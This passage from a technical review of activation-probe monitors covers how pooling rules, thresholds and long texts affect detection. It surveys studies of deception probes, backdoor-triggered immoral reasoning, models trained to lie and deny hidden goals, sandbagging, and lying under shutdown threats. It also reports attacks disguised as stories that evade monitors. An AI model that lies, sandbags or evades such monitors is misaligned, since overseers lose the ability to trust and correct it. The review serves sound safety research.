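A lower threshold would fix the mean if the other tokens all scored 0, but real scores are noisy. If each token's score includes independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 4, the mean separates texts that contain the lie from equally long texts that don't with an AUROC of 0.84 at 200 tokens and 0.59 at 4,000. As the number of tokens n grows, the lie's contribution to the mean shrinks as 1/n but the noise shrinks only as 1/√n, so the mean eventually ranks the texts little better than chance.

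*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) measured dilution using contrasting versions of the same claim. The difference between the versions' mean-pooled activations had the same direction as the difference between their last-token activations (the cosine was 0.99999 over 5,030 claims), but was smaller by a factor equal to the number of tokens. Causal attention produces exactly this result when two texts differ only in their last token, because the earlier activations are identical and cancel out. Undoing the division by length raised the AUROC of difference-of-means probes by only 0.022. But it reduced the share of statements the probes classified as true from 66% to 55% on a set of simple factual statements, so pooling had affected the threshold much more than the ranking.

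Taking the maximum avoids dilution but raises more false alarms as the text grows. If an innocent token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of crossing the threshold, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n tokens does so is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ.

The chance of a false alarm is then 0.2% over 200 tokens and 9.5% over 10,000, and a false alarm is almost certain over a million. Scores of neighbouring tokens are usually correlated, so false alarms tend to cluster and the true chances would be lower, but they still rise with length. A developer can compensate with a stricter threshold for long texts, but this misses weaker signals.

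Rolling windows are a compromise that reduces noise while preserving high scores sustained over a passage. If the noise is independent across tokens, averaging ten tokens divides its standard deviation by √10, or about 3.2, while a twenty-token passage keeps its full score of 4. An exponential moving average with α = 0.5 reduces noise only as much as averaging three tokens would, so one or two stray high scores can still push it over the threshold. Both rules rely on the evidence being concentrated in one place.

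When a rule keeps the highest token score, as maximum pooling does, later tokens cannot lower an early high score. If a model considers lying, rejects the idea and answers honestly, the response stays flagged. That suits an early-warning monitor, but not one meant to judge the final answer.

In *Monitoring the Internal Monologue*, Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues (2026) tracked probe scores through the traces of seven reasoning models. When a probe read only the latest token, its probability changed by 0.26 on average from one token to the next, which makes any single reading unreliable. A running mean was smooth but responded less and less as the trace grew. They preferred a cumulative maximum, computed separately for each dimension of a transformed activation and then passed to a learned classifier. Because the maximum is taken before the classifier, the final score can fall as well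 as rise. Pooled probes also predicted harmful answers much better than last-token probes.

A running mean can be misleading at the beginning of a trace, when it averages only a few tokens. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) plants errors in reasoning traces and finds that the running score of a clean trace could briefly exceed the threshold early on, then settle below it. In traces with an error, the score crossed the threshold once the wrong number entered the average and stayed above it. A monitor that raises an alarm at the first crossing would flag some clean traces whose final score is below the threshold.

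### Google DeepMind's test on very long prompts

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind study from January 2026, tested most of these rules on texts far longer than a typical reasoning trace. Its probes are meant to detect prompts that ask Gemini 2.5 Flash for help with cyberattacks. None of the 3,175 training prompts was long. They consisted of 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 attacks that develop over several turns.

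The long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers made them by surrounding short requests with code from public repositories, and put the attacks at the start, at the end or just before the last repository. They set each probe's threshold on short prompts, counting a false alarm on everyday traffic as ten times as bad as a miss. The error rates therefore measure how well each probe and its threshold together transfer from short texts to long ones. The study doesn't report a separate AUROC for the long prompts.

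The researchers designed two new kinds of probe for this problem. Both first pass each activation through a small neural network, giving a transformed vector y_j. MultiMax then uses several value vectors v_k, finds the highest-scoring token for each one, and adds up the results:

score = Σ_k max_j (v_k·y_j).

The other design, which they selected for further experiments, computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average. The window limits how many irrelevant tokens the probe has to ignore, which matters because an attention probe can usually ignore 190 of them but not 900,000.

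| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 63.32% | 6.18% |
| Linear probe, exponential moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 5.41% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 35.91% | 3.53% |
| Trained with attention, maximum at test time | 0.0% | 43.97% | 2.70% | 21.93% |
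| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.76% | 30.50% | 5.35% |
| Rolling-window attention (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 26.25% | 2.64% |
| Attention, with long prompts in training | 1.34% | 1.17% | 29.34% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.06% | 0.7% | 13.51% | 2.04% |

The long-prompt columns closely match the two worked examples. Mean pooling missed nearly every attack, and attention pooling missed seven in eight. Probes trained with attention pooling but scored by the maximum at test time caught every attack, but they also flagged 44% of the harmless prompts. The paper attributes attention pooling's weakness on long prompts to false alarms, but its figures show many misses and no false alarms.

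Attention did well once training included long prompts, so their activations contained the information needed to detect the attacks. But training on long prompts cost 22 times as much, mainly because the activations for million-token prompts don't fit in an accelerator's memory. The rolling-window design came close to the same accuracy when trained only on short prompts. When the researchers resampled their training runs, it beat each of the older designs more than 99% of the time.

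They also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to search for probe designs. Starting from an attention probe, the search produced a design that keeps both the highest and lowest values of each feature across the text. Its test error of 2.53% was statistically indistinguishable from that of the rolling-window probe. The search used some long prompts to score candidate designs, but none to train the probes. On public datasets where the test texts resembled the training texts, ordinary attention was among the best designs, so the argument for windows and maxima depends on the probe being used on longer texts than it was trained on.

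Multi-turn attacks remained difficult to detect. They start with innocent or ambiguous requests and gradually become malicious, so no single short passage may reveal the attack. The selected probe missed 26% of them. The exponential moving average missed only 5%, but it also flagged 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, which makes it nearly useless there. The training data included just 41 multi-turn attacks, which may have contributed as much to these errors as the pooling did. Malicious intent that builds gradually over a reasoning trace could be difficult to detect for the same reason.

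Gemini 2.5 Flash and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had lower weighted errors (2.04% and 2.21%) than any of the probes, although the paper's text says one probe beat all the language models. But the probes cost over 10,000 times less to run, so the researchers combined a probe with a language model in a cascade. The system accepts prompts that the probe scores below a lower threshold, flags those above an upper threshold, and sends the rest to the language model. One such cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. At the setting with the lowest error, the probe sent 8% of prompts to the language model according to the main text, or about 3% according to an appendix. The uncertainty ranges for most settings overlap, so the evidence for the cost saving is much stronger than the evidence for the gain in accuracy.

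When the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro disguise attacks as parts of a story, the selected probe missed 42% of the attacks and Flash missed 21%. They conclude that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of attackers who adapt to the monitor.

All these probes score the user's input rather than the model's output. This limits what the study can show about monitoring reasoning, but it makes the study a fairly clean test of length, because the added code is irrelevant to the request, the correct label stays the same, and the model does no reasoning between the attack and the end of the text. A 10,000-token trace is about one-ninetieth as long as these prompts, so dilution and false alarms should be milder there. But the extra text in a trace is the model's own thinking about the request, which may resemble what the probe is meant to detect much more than unrelated code does.

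### A signal that fades after the first steps

Gemini's prompts were fixed when the probes read them. During a reasoning trace, the model keeps computing, so the activations that distinguish a bad case may appear at one point and disappear later.

*Ulterior Motives* (Ramjee, April 2026) studied this in a model that reasons in vectors instead of words. At each reasoning step, the model feeds its own activation back in as the next input, so there is no written trace. Ramjee trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, on 10,000 everyday moral dilemmas and tested it on another 1,000. An arming trigger in the prompt was meant to make the model reason immorally while still choosing the moral action. Adding a release trigger made it choose the immoral action as well. The model's outputs followed this pattern, with 91.7% moral under the arming trigger alone, 94.2% with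 no trigger and 12.4% with both.

He then trained linear probes at each of six reasoning steps to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger. The main test was whether the probes could distinguish prompts with only the arming trigger from prompts with neither trigger, whose outputs are almost equally moral.

| Reasoning step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
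| Armed cases missed, out of 1,000 | 113 | 161 | 226 | 298 | 369 | 437 |
| Ordinary cases flagged, out of 1,000 | 94 | 92 | 91 | 90 | 86 | 83 |
| AUROC | 0.951 | 0.922 | 0.874 | 0.803 | 0.724 | 0.651 |
| AUROC using the mean of all steps so far | 0.951 | 0.934 | 0.901 | 0.862 | 0.808 | 0.761 |

Missed cases nearly quadrupled while false alarms stayed at about 90. Someone who checked only the false-positive rate would think the probe was equally reliable at every step. A lower threshold could recover some of the missed cases at step six, but the fall in AUROC means that the ranking had become worse too. (The counts imply an accuracy of 74.0% at step six, whereas the paper's main table gives 58.3%. Accuracy falls steadily by either measure.)

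Averaging over six steps lowered AUROC from 0.951 to 0.761, so averaging can dilute the signal even in a short trace if the signal is strong only at the start. The average still did better than the last step alone.

Ramjee interprets the pattern as planning followed by suppression, in which the model begins with immoral reasoning and then corrects course. The activations fit this, since armed cases start closer to those with both triggers and end closer to ordinary ones. But a simpler explanation is that the probe may be detecting leftover traces of the arming trigger, which is present in every positive case and absent from every negative one, in both training and testing. Those traces could fade as the model moves further from the prompt. The experiment shows that a detectable difference can disappear within a few steps, but it is weaker evidence about where immoral intentions occur in the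 reasoning, particularly for models that reason in words.

### Motivated reasoning before and after the trace

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, studied written reasoning in larger models. They gave Qwen3-8B with thinking on, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-4B multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that pointed to one of the options. The hint was an expert's opinion, an earlier answer attributed to the model, or a metadata tag naming the correct choice. If a model switched to the hinted option, they labelled its reasoning motivated. If it would have chosen that option anyway, they labelled its reasoning aligned. For the expert and metadata hints, they excluded traces that mentioned the hint, so the remaining text didn't openly reveal the hint's influence.

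Their probes read one token, either just before the trace began or at its end. Before the trace, the probes predicted which cases would turn out to be motivated with an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.82 across models, datasets and types of hint. On the narrower task of separating motivated from aligned cases, the pre-trace probe did about as well as GPT-5-nano reading the complete trace. The end-of-trace probe did better than GPT-5-nano, though by less for Llama than for the other two models. GPT-5-nano is a small model, and a stronger one might have matched the probe. The main probes were non-linear, using a kernel method that usually beat linear probes, especially before the trace.

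To follow the signal in between, they trained probes to recover which option the hint had named. For Qwen3-8B on MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam) with the expert hint, accuracy at layer 20 was 0.99 at the start of the trace, close to the chance level of 0.25 in the middle, and 0.95 near the end. The hint stayed in the prompt, so the model could attend to it again at any point. A probe's failure to recover the hint from one token halfway through therefore doesn't mean that the model had stopped using it. The signal only faded in Ramjee's experiment but came back here, so reading the earliest tokens isn't a safe general rule.

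A probe that reads only the user's prompt is unaffected by the length of the reasoning trace, and for Qwen3 its score would be the same with thinking on or off. But the same score may predict different behavior in the two modes. A model that would follow a hint when answering directly might not follow it after reasoning, and the probe could not detect this difference.

### When the answer becomes readable

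In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) studied when a model's final answer first becomes readable from its activations. They tested two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, on four-option questions from MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of MMLU that depends largely on recall, and GPQA-Diamond, a harder subset of the GPQA science questions. Their probes predict which option the model will choose, not whether it is being deceptive or harmful.

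One experiment compared linear probes, which read one token, with attention probes trained on traces cut off at random points so that they would work at any length. Averaged over all positions in DeepSeek-R1's MMLU traces, the best attention probe predicted the final answer 87.98% of the time and the best linear probe 31.85%. An attention probe trained on random labels reached 28.24%, so the best attention probe was reading information from the model rather than solving the questions itself.

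The very large gap shows that a linear probe can rarely recover the answer from the activation of an arbitrary token in a trace. It doesn't show that attention is better than other pooling methods, because the comparison didn't include a mean or maximum probe. Mirtaheri and Belkin's single-token probes could do well because they always read the same point, just before the trace or at its end, and were trained on data from that point. A chat probe that reads the last token of an answer has no equally natural token to read halfway through a trace.

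The answer became readable earlier in the trace on easier questions. On MMLU, the attention probe could often predict DeepSeek-R1's answer from the beginning, long before Gemini 2.5 Flash, which monitored the text, could infer it, though Gemini caught up as the trace went on. On the harder GPQA-Diamond, both started low and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the two improved, which for DeepSeek-R1 was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. The contrast between benchmarks was weaker for GPT-OSS, at 0.435 and 0.227. Timing also depended on model size. In the smallest distilled version of R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, the probe started near chance on MMLU and improved sharply only in the second half of the trace.

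A monitor tuned on easy questions could therefore learn to rely on early tokens, which carry little signal when the question is hard. Backtracking and sudden realisations in the text were about half as common per step in traces where the probe was highly confident throughout as in other traces, but they didn't reliably coincide with jumps in the probe's confidence.

The researchers also used the probe to stop reasoning early, once its confidence in an answer was high enough. Goodfire's own summary, *Reasoning Theater*, reports that stopping DeepSeek-R1 at 95% confidence saved 67.7% of its tokens on MMLU and kept 96.7% of its accuracy. On GPQA-Diamond, it saved 33.4% with no loss of accuracy. Using the same threshold on both benchmarks requires 95% confidence to correspond to the same accuracy on each, although the probes were trained only on MMLU. This roughly held for DeepSeek-R1, but the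 GPT-OSS probe became overconfident on the harder GPQA-Diamond questions.

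## Deception probes on chat lies and on models that reason

The probes in the last few studies predicted hints, answers and attacks. Deception is harder to label, because a false statement is a lie only if the model represents it as false. Most work on detecting deception builds on one probe from early 2025, when researchers still mostly studied chat models.

### The Apollo probe

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, published the probe in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai et al., February 2025). The researchers trained it on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a Meta chat model with no reasoning mode.

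One of their two training sets consists of pairs of very short conversations. The user asks the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world in one, and a dishonest person in the other. The model's reply is the same statement both times, so the probe can't learn from its wording. Any difference in the activations has to come from the instruction, which reaches the reply's tokens through attention. They hope this difference is something like an intention to deceive, and that the same direction will show up when the model deceives for some other reason.

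The method is simple enough that other groups have rebuilt it. Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, took activations from layer 22 of the model's 80, normalised them, and fitted a logistic regression to 306 training pairs with a fairly strong penalty (λ = 10). Their probe reached an AUROC of 0.963 on Apollo's role-play test, where the model plays characters who have a reason to lie.

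Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also trained a probe on answers to simple role-play scenarios. They tested their probes in more realistic cases, such as a model that conceals insider trading or deliberately does badly on a safety evaluation. AUROC ranged from 0.96 to 0.999 across the test sets. With the threshold set to flag 1% of unrelated chat, the probe caught 95–99% of deceptive responses. However, Cooney and colleagues (discussed below) later found an error in how the released code set that threshold. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still judged the probes too weak to serve as a robust defence.

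In the paired design, the instruction changes the model's intention but also tells the model to act a part, and a probe may detect the acting. This weakness affects all work that relies on the design. Casademunt and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Natarajan and colleagues that the choice of instruction accounts for most of a probe's performance, and they tried ten wordings before choosing one for each of their own models.

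### How much detectors lose within chat

A probe trained on chat lies may do badly on a reasoning model because the model reasons or because the lies are of a different kind, as they usually are. Detectors often fail on new kinds of lie even when nothing else has changed, so any effect of mode has to be judged against the drop in performance that new kinds of lie cause on their own.

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) is a test set that includes lies induced by prompts and lies instilled by fine-tuning. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) report in *Did you lie?* that Apollo-style probes and a rival method based on follow-up questions both scored near chance in many of the Liars' Bench settings. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers correctly passed as honest, so chance is 0.5 however common lies are.

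Incorrect labels may explain part of this. In one Liars' Bench setting, models face questions about dangerous science under pressure not to help, and a wrong answer to a question they can otherwise answer counts as a lie. Cooney and colleagues had another model recheck the answer key for Llama-3.3-70B's responses. That model disagreed with the key on 34% of the responses labeled as lies and 13% of those labeled as honest.

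In August 2026, Anthropic published a larger test, *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026). The researchers fine-tuned whole language models, instead of using probes, to read a conversation and answer a question such as "Did you lie?" with a single letter. To collect lies, they asked a model a question neutrally and recorded its answer, then asked again under pressure, for example by threatening it with shutdown or giving it a role to play. An answer that contradicted the first one was a candidate lie. GPT-5 then reviewed the candidates with full information and changed about a quarter of the labels. The data set has about 200,000 examples from 12 settings and eight model families.

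Gemma-3 detectors were trained on half the kinds of lie and tested on the other half. Fine-tuning raised AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data. On new kinds, AUROC levelled off at 0.70–0.75, barely better than asking the same model without fine-tuning. Longer training and a wider mix of training lies didn't close the gap, and most of the improvement came from the first 400 examples.

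The detectors transferred little, and mostly between lies that were superficially similar. A detector trained on models that denied an ability in one task also caught models that deliberately played bad chess, since both involve claiming to be unable to do something. Detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never caught sandbagging (deliberate underperformance).

Hopkins and colleagues offer three explanations. First, the model may have no access to the cause of its own answer. In one setting, few-shot examples teach the model that a star marks the right option, and it later picks a wrong starred option and justifies the choice with an argument about the subject. If the part of the model that writes the justification never receives the information that the star mattered, it has no knowledge of a lie for a probe to detect. Second, some labelled lies may be reflexes, such as agreeing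 with a confident user. Third, while a model plays a press officer, it may not hold the belief it is supposed to be hiding.

These explanations apply to probes as well, because a probe trained on such labels would learn to detect the same thing. But the numbers for fine-tuned models don't carry over directly, because a fine-tuned model can draw on every layer and token, which gives it more ways to find a general signal or memorise a setting. Probes do have similar trouble, though. Those that Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues trained on ordinary falsehoods did little better than chance on sycophantic lies. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for targeting particular kinds of deception instead of seeking a universal detector.

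Casademunt and colleagues studied Alibaba's Qwen3 models, which often give false answers about topics that are politically sensitive in China, such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests, without being asked to lie. The models occasionally answer the same questions correctly, which suggests that they know the facts. The researchers trained Apollo-style probes on Qwen3-32B, which lets users turn thinking on or off, and on Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which always reasons and writes a trace even when someone inserts the marker that should end it.

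| AUROC of an Apollo-style probe | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play lies | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| True and false answers to trick questions (TruthfulQA) | 0.61 | 0.53 |
| Answers on censored topics (10 development questions) | 0.55 | 0.56 |

These figures probably overstate performance, since the researchers chose the layer and the instruction based on their results on these same sets. On the 90 censored-topic questions held out for the main test, the probe for the always-reasoning model did nearly as well as asking that model to classify its own answers, while the probe for Qwen3-32B did worse than asking Qwen3-32B to do the same. These results show no sign that reasoning hurts a probe, but the two models also differ in size and training, which could easily hide a real effect of mode.

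At a threshold that flags 1% of ordinary chat, the probes flagged 50% and 57% of the untruthful answers on censored topics, even though they ranked those answers only slightly above truthful ones. This can happen because the 1% rate was measured on unrelated conversations. The probes probably give high scores to most answers about Tiananmen or Falun Gong, whether true or false.

In Hopkins and colleagues' study, a new kind of lie alone lowered AUROC by 0.20 to 0.25. If a chat probe's AUROC falls by that much on a reasoning model, the reasoning may not have caused any of the drop.

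### Models that admit the lie in their reasoning

The June 2026 study by Cooney, Africa and Irving at AISI is the broadest test so far of lie detectors on models that reason. Researchers often evaluate such detectors on model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave. But a model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes otherwise. Training may instead have changed its belief or taught it to repeat the sentence by reflex. The AISI team surveyed seven families of open model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

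Many of those organisms come from Llama-3.3-70B, the model Apollo used, whose reports about itself are unreliable. When asked about four hidden behaviours it had not been trained to have, it gave false confessions in 17.5–20% of cases, compared with 0–2.5% for two recent Qwen models. It is also weak by current standards, scoring 14 on a general capability index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, while the best open model in the AISI study scores 54.

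The team trained its own model organisms from two reasoning models, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.6-27B, so that the belief behind each lie could be verified. It used seven types of organism on each model, except for one combination that didn't lie consistently enough, which left 13 organisms. One type believes that the user is a woman, and another that the user is a man. A third makes plausible mistakes on mathematics questions asked in English but answers correctly in any other language. Of the other four, one avoids helping with things that harm animals, one flatters Anthropic researchers, one invents citations about AI safety, and one subtly promotes itself over other models.

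The team trained the model using a form of distillation. They wrote a system prompt describing the hidden behaviour, including how to reason about it and how to deny it, and had the original model answer roughly 2,000 questions under that prompt. GPT-5.5 made small corrections to the transcripts. The team then removed the system prompt from the transcripts and fine-tuned the model on the rest, so that it learned the behaviour without needing the prompt.

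The resulting model states the truth in its trace and denies it in its answer. Asked directly about the user's gender, one organism reasons that it knows the user is female and should deny this, then tells the user it has no information about this. When asked to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French, it uses the feminine *allée*, which is evidence that the belief affects more than one rehearsed reply. On similar questions from outside the training data, the gender organisms built on Qwen3.5 acted on the belief 60% of the time, and those built on Qwen3.6 did so 78% of the time. On 94% of new questions, the mathematics organisms reasoned about underperforming. The team also discarded any lie whose trace didn't clearly show the belief.

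### Four detectors and a follow-up question

For comparison, the team built a set of prompted lies called Varied Deception. It uses trivia questions that the model answers correctly under a neutral prompt, and pairs each with one of 64 system prompts that encourage honesty and one of 64 that induce lying, through pressure, role-play or plain instruction. It ran four detectors on these lies and on the organisms:

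- The Apollo probe. The team cut each training statement off five words before its end and trained on the last five tokens that remained. When scoring a response, it averaged over the tokens of the answer and skipped the reasoning trace.
- A new probe called Did-You-Lie. After the model's answer, the user asks whether it lied, and the probe reads the activation at the model's "yes" or "no". The model may reason before replying.
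- A classifier that never looks at activations. It asks the model 50 yes-or-no questions unrelated to the lie, with reasoning off, and uses the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no".
- A judge, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the whole transcript including the reasoning trace but not the system prompt.

Did-You-Lie might generalise better because of its training data. The model says which country a famous city is in, under a prompt to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it. Both an honest model and one that denies its lie answer "no" to the follow-up question, so the probe can't rely on that word and has to find some other difference between a true denial and a false one. The probe also reads a single token in a known place, however long the trace was, which avoids the problems of pooling over long texts.

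The team trained the two probes and the 50-question classifier separately for every model, including every organism, and set each detector's threshold to flag 1% of ordinary chat.

All four detectors were better at catching prompted lies in more capable models, across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The rank correlation between a detector's balanced accuracy and the model's capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. This goes against the worry that lies will automatically be harder to detect in stronger models, at least when a prompt asks for the lie and nobody has trained the model to beat the detector.

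The three detectors that don't read the trace did much worse on the organisms. The last column below, which is not from the study, gives the highest balanced accuracy any threshold would reach at the same AUROC if scores were Gaussian with equal spread in both classes, Φ(Φ⁻¹(AUROC)/√2).

| Detector (medians) | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, organisms | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, organisms | Balanced accuracy at the best threshold, organisms |
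|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.59 |

Apollo's balanced accuracy collapsed to chance on the organisms' answers, while Did-You-Lie kept some signal. Most of this difference comes from the threshold, because the two probes ranked the answers equally well by AUROC. Did-You-Lie came within a few points of the best balanced accuracy its ranking allowed, but Apollo's threshold, set on ordinary chat, did not separate the organisms' lies from their honest answers. Roughly half of Apollo's 33-point drop comes from worse ranking and the other half from the badly placed threshold. This split is approximate because the figures are medians over several models.

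The judge that read the trace scored 0.82. Cooney and colleagues warn that this overstates how well it does, because they had kept only lies whose traces showed the model's belief. Even so, the score seems surprisingly far from perfect for such traces. The judge had scored 0.97 and 0.95 on prompted lies from the two original Qwen models. The team guessed at the judge's threshold, setting it at 8 on a suspicion scale of 0 to 10, which may explain some of the drop.

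To find out why the probes failed, the team gave the system prompts that had produced the gender organisms to the original Qwen3.5-27B, which made it tell the same lie without fine-tuning. The Apollo probe failed here too, with a balanced accuracy of 0.50 and an AUROC of 0.68. Did-You-Lie did well, with a balanced accuracy of 0.85 and an AUROC of 0.90–0.93. So the Apollo probe seems to detect this kind of lie poorly whether it comes from prompting or fine-tuning, while Did-You-Lie detects it poorly only after fine-tuning. This is the most informative result in the paper, though it covers only one behaviour on one model.

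Small changes to the detectors had little effect on their median scores. Asking "Were you being honest?" or whether the answer was truthful lowered the Did-You-Lie probe's median on prompted lies from 0.82 to 0.79. Training the Apollo probe on Natarajan and colleagues' more varied pairs lowered its median from 0.84 to 0.81, though its scores rose sharply on some models and fell sharply on others.

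Cooney and colleagues think lie detectors could plausibly become one useful tool among several for an auditor. They consider it far out of reach with current methods for a detector to support confident claims about what a model believes, such as at least a 95% probability that the model does not believe it has a particular goal. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) later improved on their probes in this setting, reporting AUROCs above 0.99 on denials of a hidden goal. It used much more varied training data and a probe that reads many layers and tokens. The low scores in the table therefore reflect the particular detectors tested and don't show that the activations lack the information.

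### Why the drop is not an effect of reasoning

The prompted and trained lies in the table both come from reasoning models, and from the same two Qwen versions. The two columns differ in how the model came to lie and in what it lies about. The prompted lies are about trivia, while the trained ones are about the model's own behaviour or knowledge. The comparison therefore doesn't support the conclusion that chat-trained probes fail on reasoning models.

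The Apollo probe also averaged over the answer alone, not the reasoning, so its scores can't show how a chat probe behaves on the text of a trace, which can include half-considered falsehoods and changes of mind. The scores are evidence only about whether a probe trained on plain statements still works on an answer that comes after a trace.

Another problem is that the organism tests include only lies whose traces openly state the model's belief. Developers would most want a probe for models that no longer write their beliefs down, and the activations of those models might be different.

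The study's results on prompted lies allow a rough comparison between models with and without a thinking mode. The four without one are Llama-3.3-70B and three older models from Google's Gemma family. The judge scored only 0.52–0.60 on these, presumably because it had no trace to read, and 0.74–0.99 on the remaining models.

| Median balanced accuracy on prompted lies | 4 models without a thinking mode | 28 models with one |
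|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.73 | 0.82 |

The second column is higher than the first, but we would expect it to be lower if a reasoning trace before the answer seriously impaired an Apollo-style probe. The reasoning models are mostly newer and more capable, and detection tends to be better on more capable models in this study, so the difference in capability could be hiding a moderate drop in detection caused by reasoning. A large drop seems unlikely, at least for probes trained separately on each model and applied only to its answers.

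### Probes trained on reasoning models

Another approach is to train the probe on a reasoning model's own lies. This tests whether the model's activations contain a detectable signal of deception, but not whether a probe transfers between modes.

In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) studied four Qwen2.5 chat models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and two reasoning models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 into the same family. Each model wrote arguments for right and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions on subjects such as business ethics and nutrition. They trained a logistic regression on the last token's activation to tell the two kinds of argument apart.

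Probe accuracy was near chance for the smallest models, about 0.8 for the 7-billion-parameter chat model, and about 0.9 for the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. In every model it peaked about two-thirds of the way through the layers. Lies were, if anything, easier to detect in the reasoning model. But this is only one pair of models, and they aren't closely matched, because DeepSeek started from a version of Qwen that Alibaba had specialised for mathematics. Each model also wrote its own arguments, so the reasoning model's wrong arguments may simply have been easier to recognise. Nobody applied the chat model's probe to the reasoning model.

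Boxo and colleagues also counted how many directions carry the signal. They trained a probe, removed its direction from the activations, trained another on what remained, and repeated this until accuracy fell to chance. This took about 20 rounds in the 3-billion-parameter model and nearly 100 in both the larger reasoning model and the 14-billion-parameter chat model. With that many directions, two probes can be equally accurate in chat but rely on different directions, so we can't tell from their accuracy in chat which would still work in another mode. This may be one reason results differ so much between models and training sets.

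The other early study, *When Thinking LLMs Lie* (2025), concerns QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba. Wang, Zhang and Sun gave the model a fact and asked a yes-or-no question about it. In one version of the system prompt, they told the model that it would be deleted if it told the truth and would stay in operation if it lied. A neutral version left out the threat. With the threat, the model lied at least 60% of the time in every subject area.

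For each of 400 facts, they subtracted the activation at the end of the neutral prompt from the activation at the end of the threatening one. Their "deception vector" was the first principal component of these differences, the direction of greatest variation. A new case counted as deceptive if its activation pointed in a similar direction. This method detected deception with 89% accuracy and was most reliable in layers a little past the middle of the network.

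The paper is about reasoning models, but the vector comes from the last token of the prompt, before the model has written any reasoning. The test is also easier than it sounds. Some prompts threatened the model, while others only told it that it could choose to lie or be honest. The model never lied in response to the second kind, so a detector that only recognised threats would be right on all of those prompts and on at least 60% of the threatening ones. If the two kinds were equally common, it would be right at least 80% of the time without detecting any deception.

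The steering result is better evidence that the direction is related to lying. When Wang and colleagues added the vector at layers 39 to 55 while the model reasoned under the "you can choose" prompt, the model lied in 40% of cases instead of none, and broke the required answer format or otherwise misbehaved in 8%. In some of these runs, the trace ended in an honest conclusion but the answer was still a lie. A monitor that read only the trace would have missed those lies, which is a good reason to probe the answer as well.

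Neither study trained a probe in one mode and tested it in the other. Together they make it likely that a linear probe can find a deception signal in a reasoning model, at the end of an argument or possibly before the reasoning starts. They don't show whether this is the same signal that a chat probe finds.

### The experiment that seems to be missing

The direct test would be to train a probe on lies a model tells with thinking off, then use it to score lies the same model tells on the same questions with thinking on. Searches of arXiv, where most of this research first appears, turned up no such experiment for deception as of December 2026, though one may exist elsewhere.

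Switching thinking on and off is not hard, so difficulty doesn't explain why this experiment is missing for deception. *Entertain, then Cancel* (2026) used the same design to study a question in linguistics, whether models take "some" to mean "some but not all". The same weights answered the same items with thinking off, with thinking cut short after a fixed number of tokens, and with thinking allowed to finish. The researchers also stopped traces at successive points and recorded which interpretation the model favoured at each. As a check, they gave Qwen3-8B an empty trace, and it chose the "not all" reading about as often as with thinking off (35.8% against 38.8%). A deception study could record activations at the same points in a trace.

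*Think Before You Lie* found that reasoning tends to make models more honest, so the same questions produce different sets of lies in the two modes. The lies that remain with reasoning may be harder to detect, and that alone could lower a probe's AUROC. A fair comparison would use questions where the model lies in both modes and label each answer anew.

Questions on censored topics might avoid this problem. Casademunt and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B on their 90 questions with reasoning on and off and found no significant difference in honesty. The same weights therefore produced two sets of answers, with similar rates of falsehood, to questions whose true answers are known. They also trained a probe on this model, but they compared its results with another model's, not between the two reasoning settings.

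## Harm probes that predict an unsafe answer from the reasoning

For harm, researchers have come closer to the experiment that is missing for deception. Chrabąszcz and colleagues trained probes on ordinary messages and used them to predict, from a reasoning model's prompt and trace, whether its answer would be harmful. The result needs careful interpretation because "harmful" can describe the user's request, the trace or the final answer, and a probe for one can score well on another.

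### Harmful requests, traces and answers

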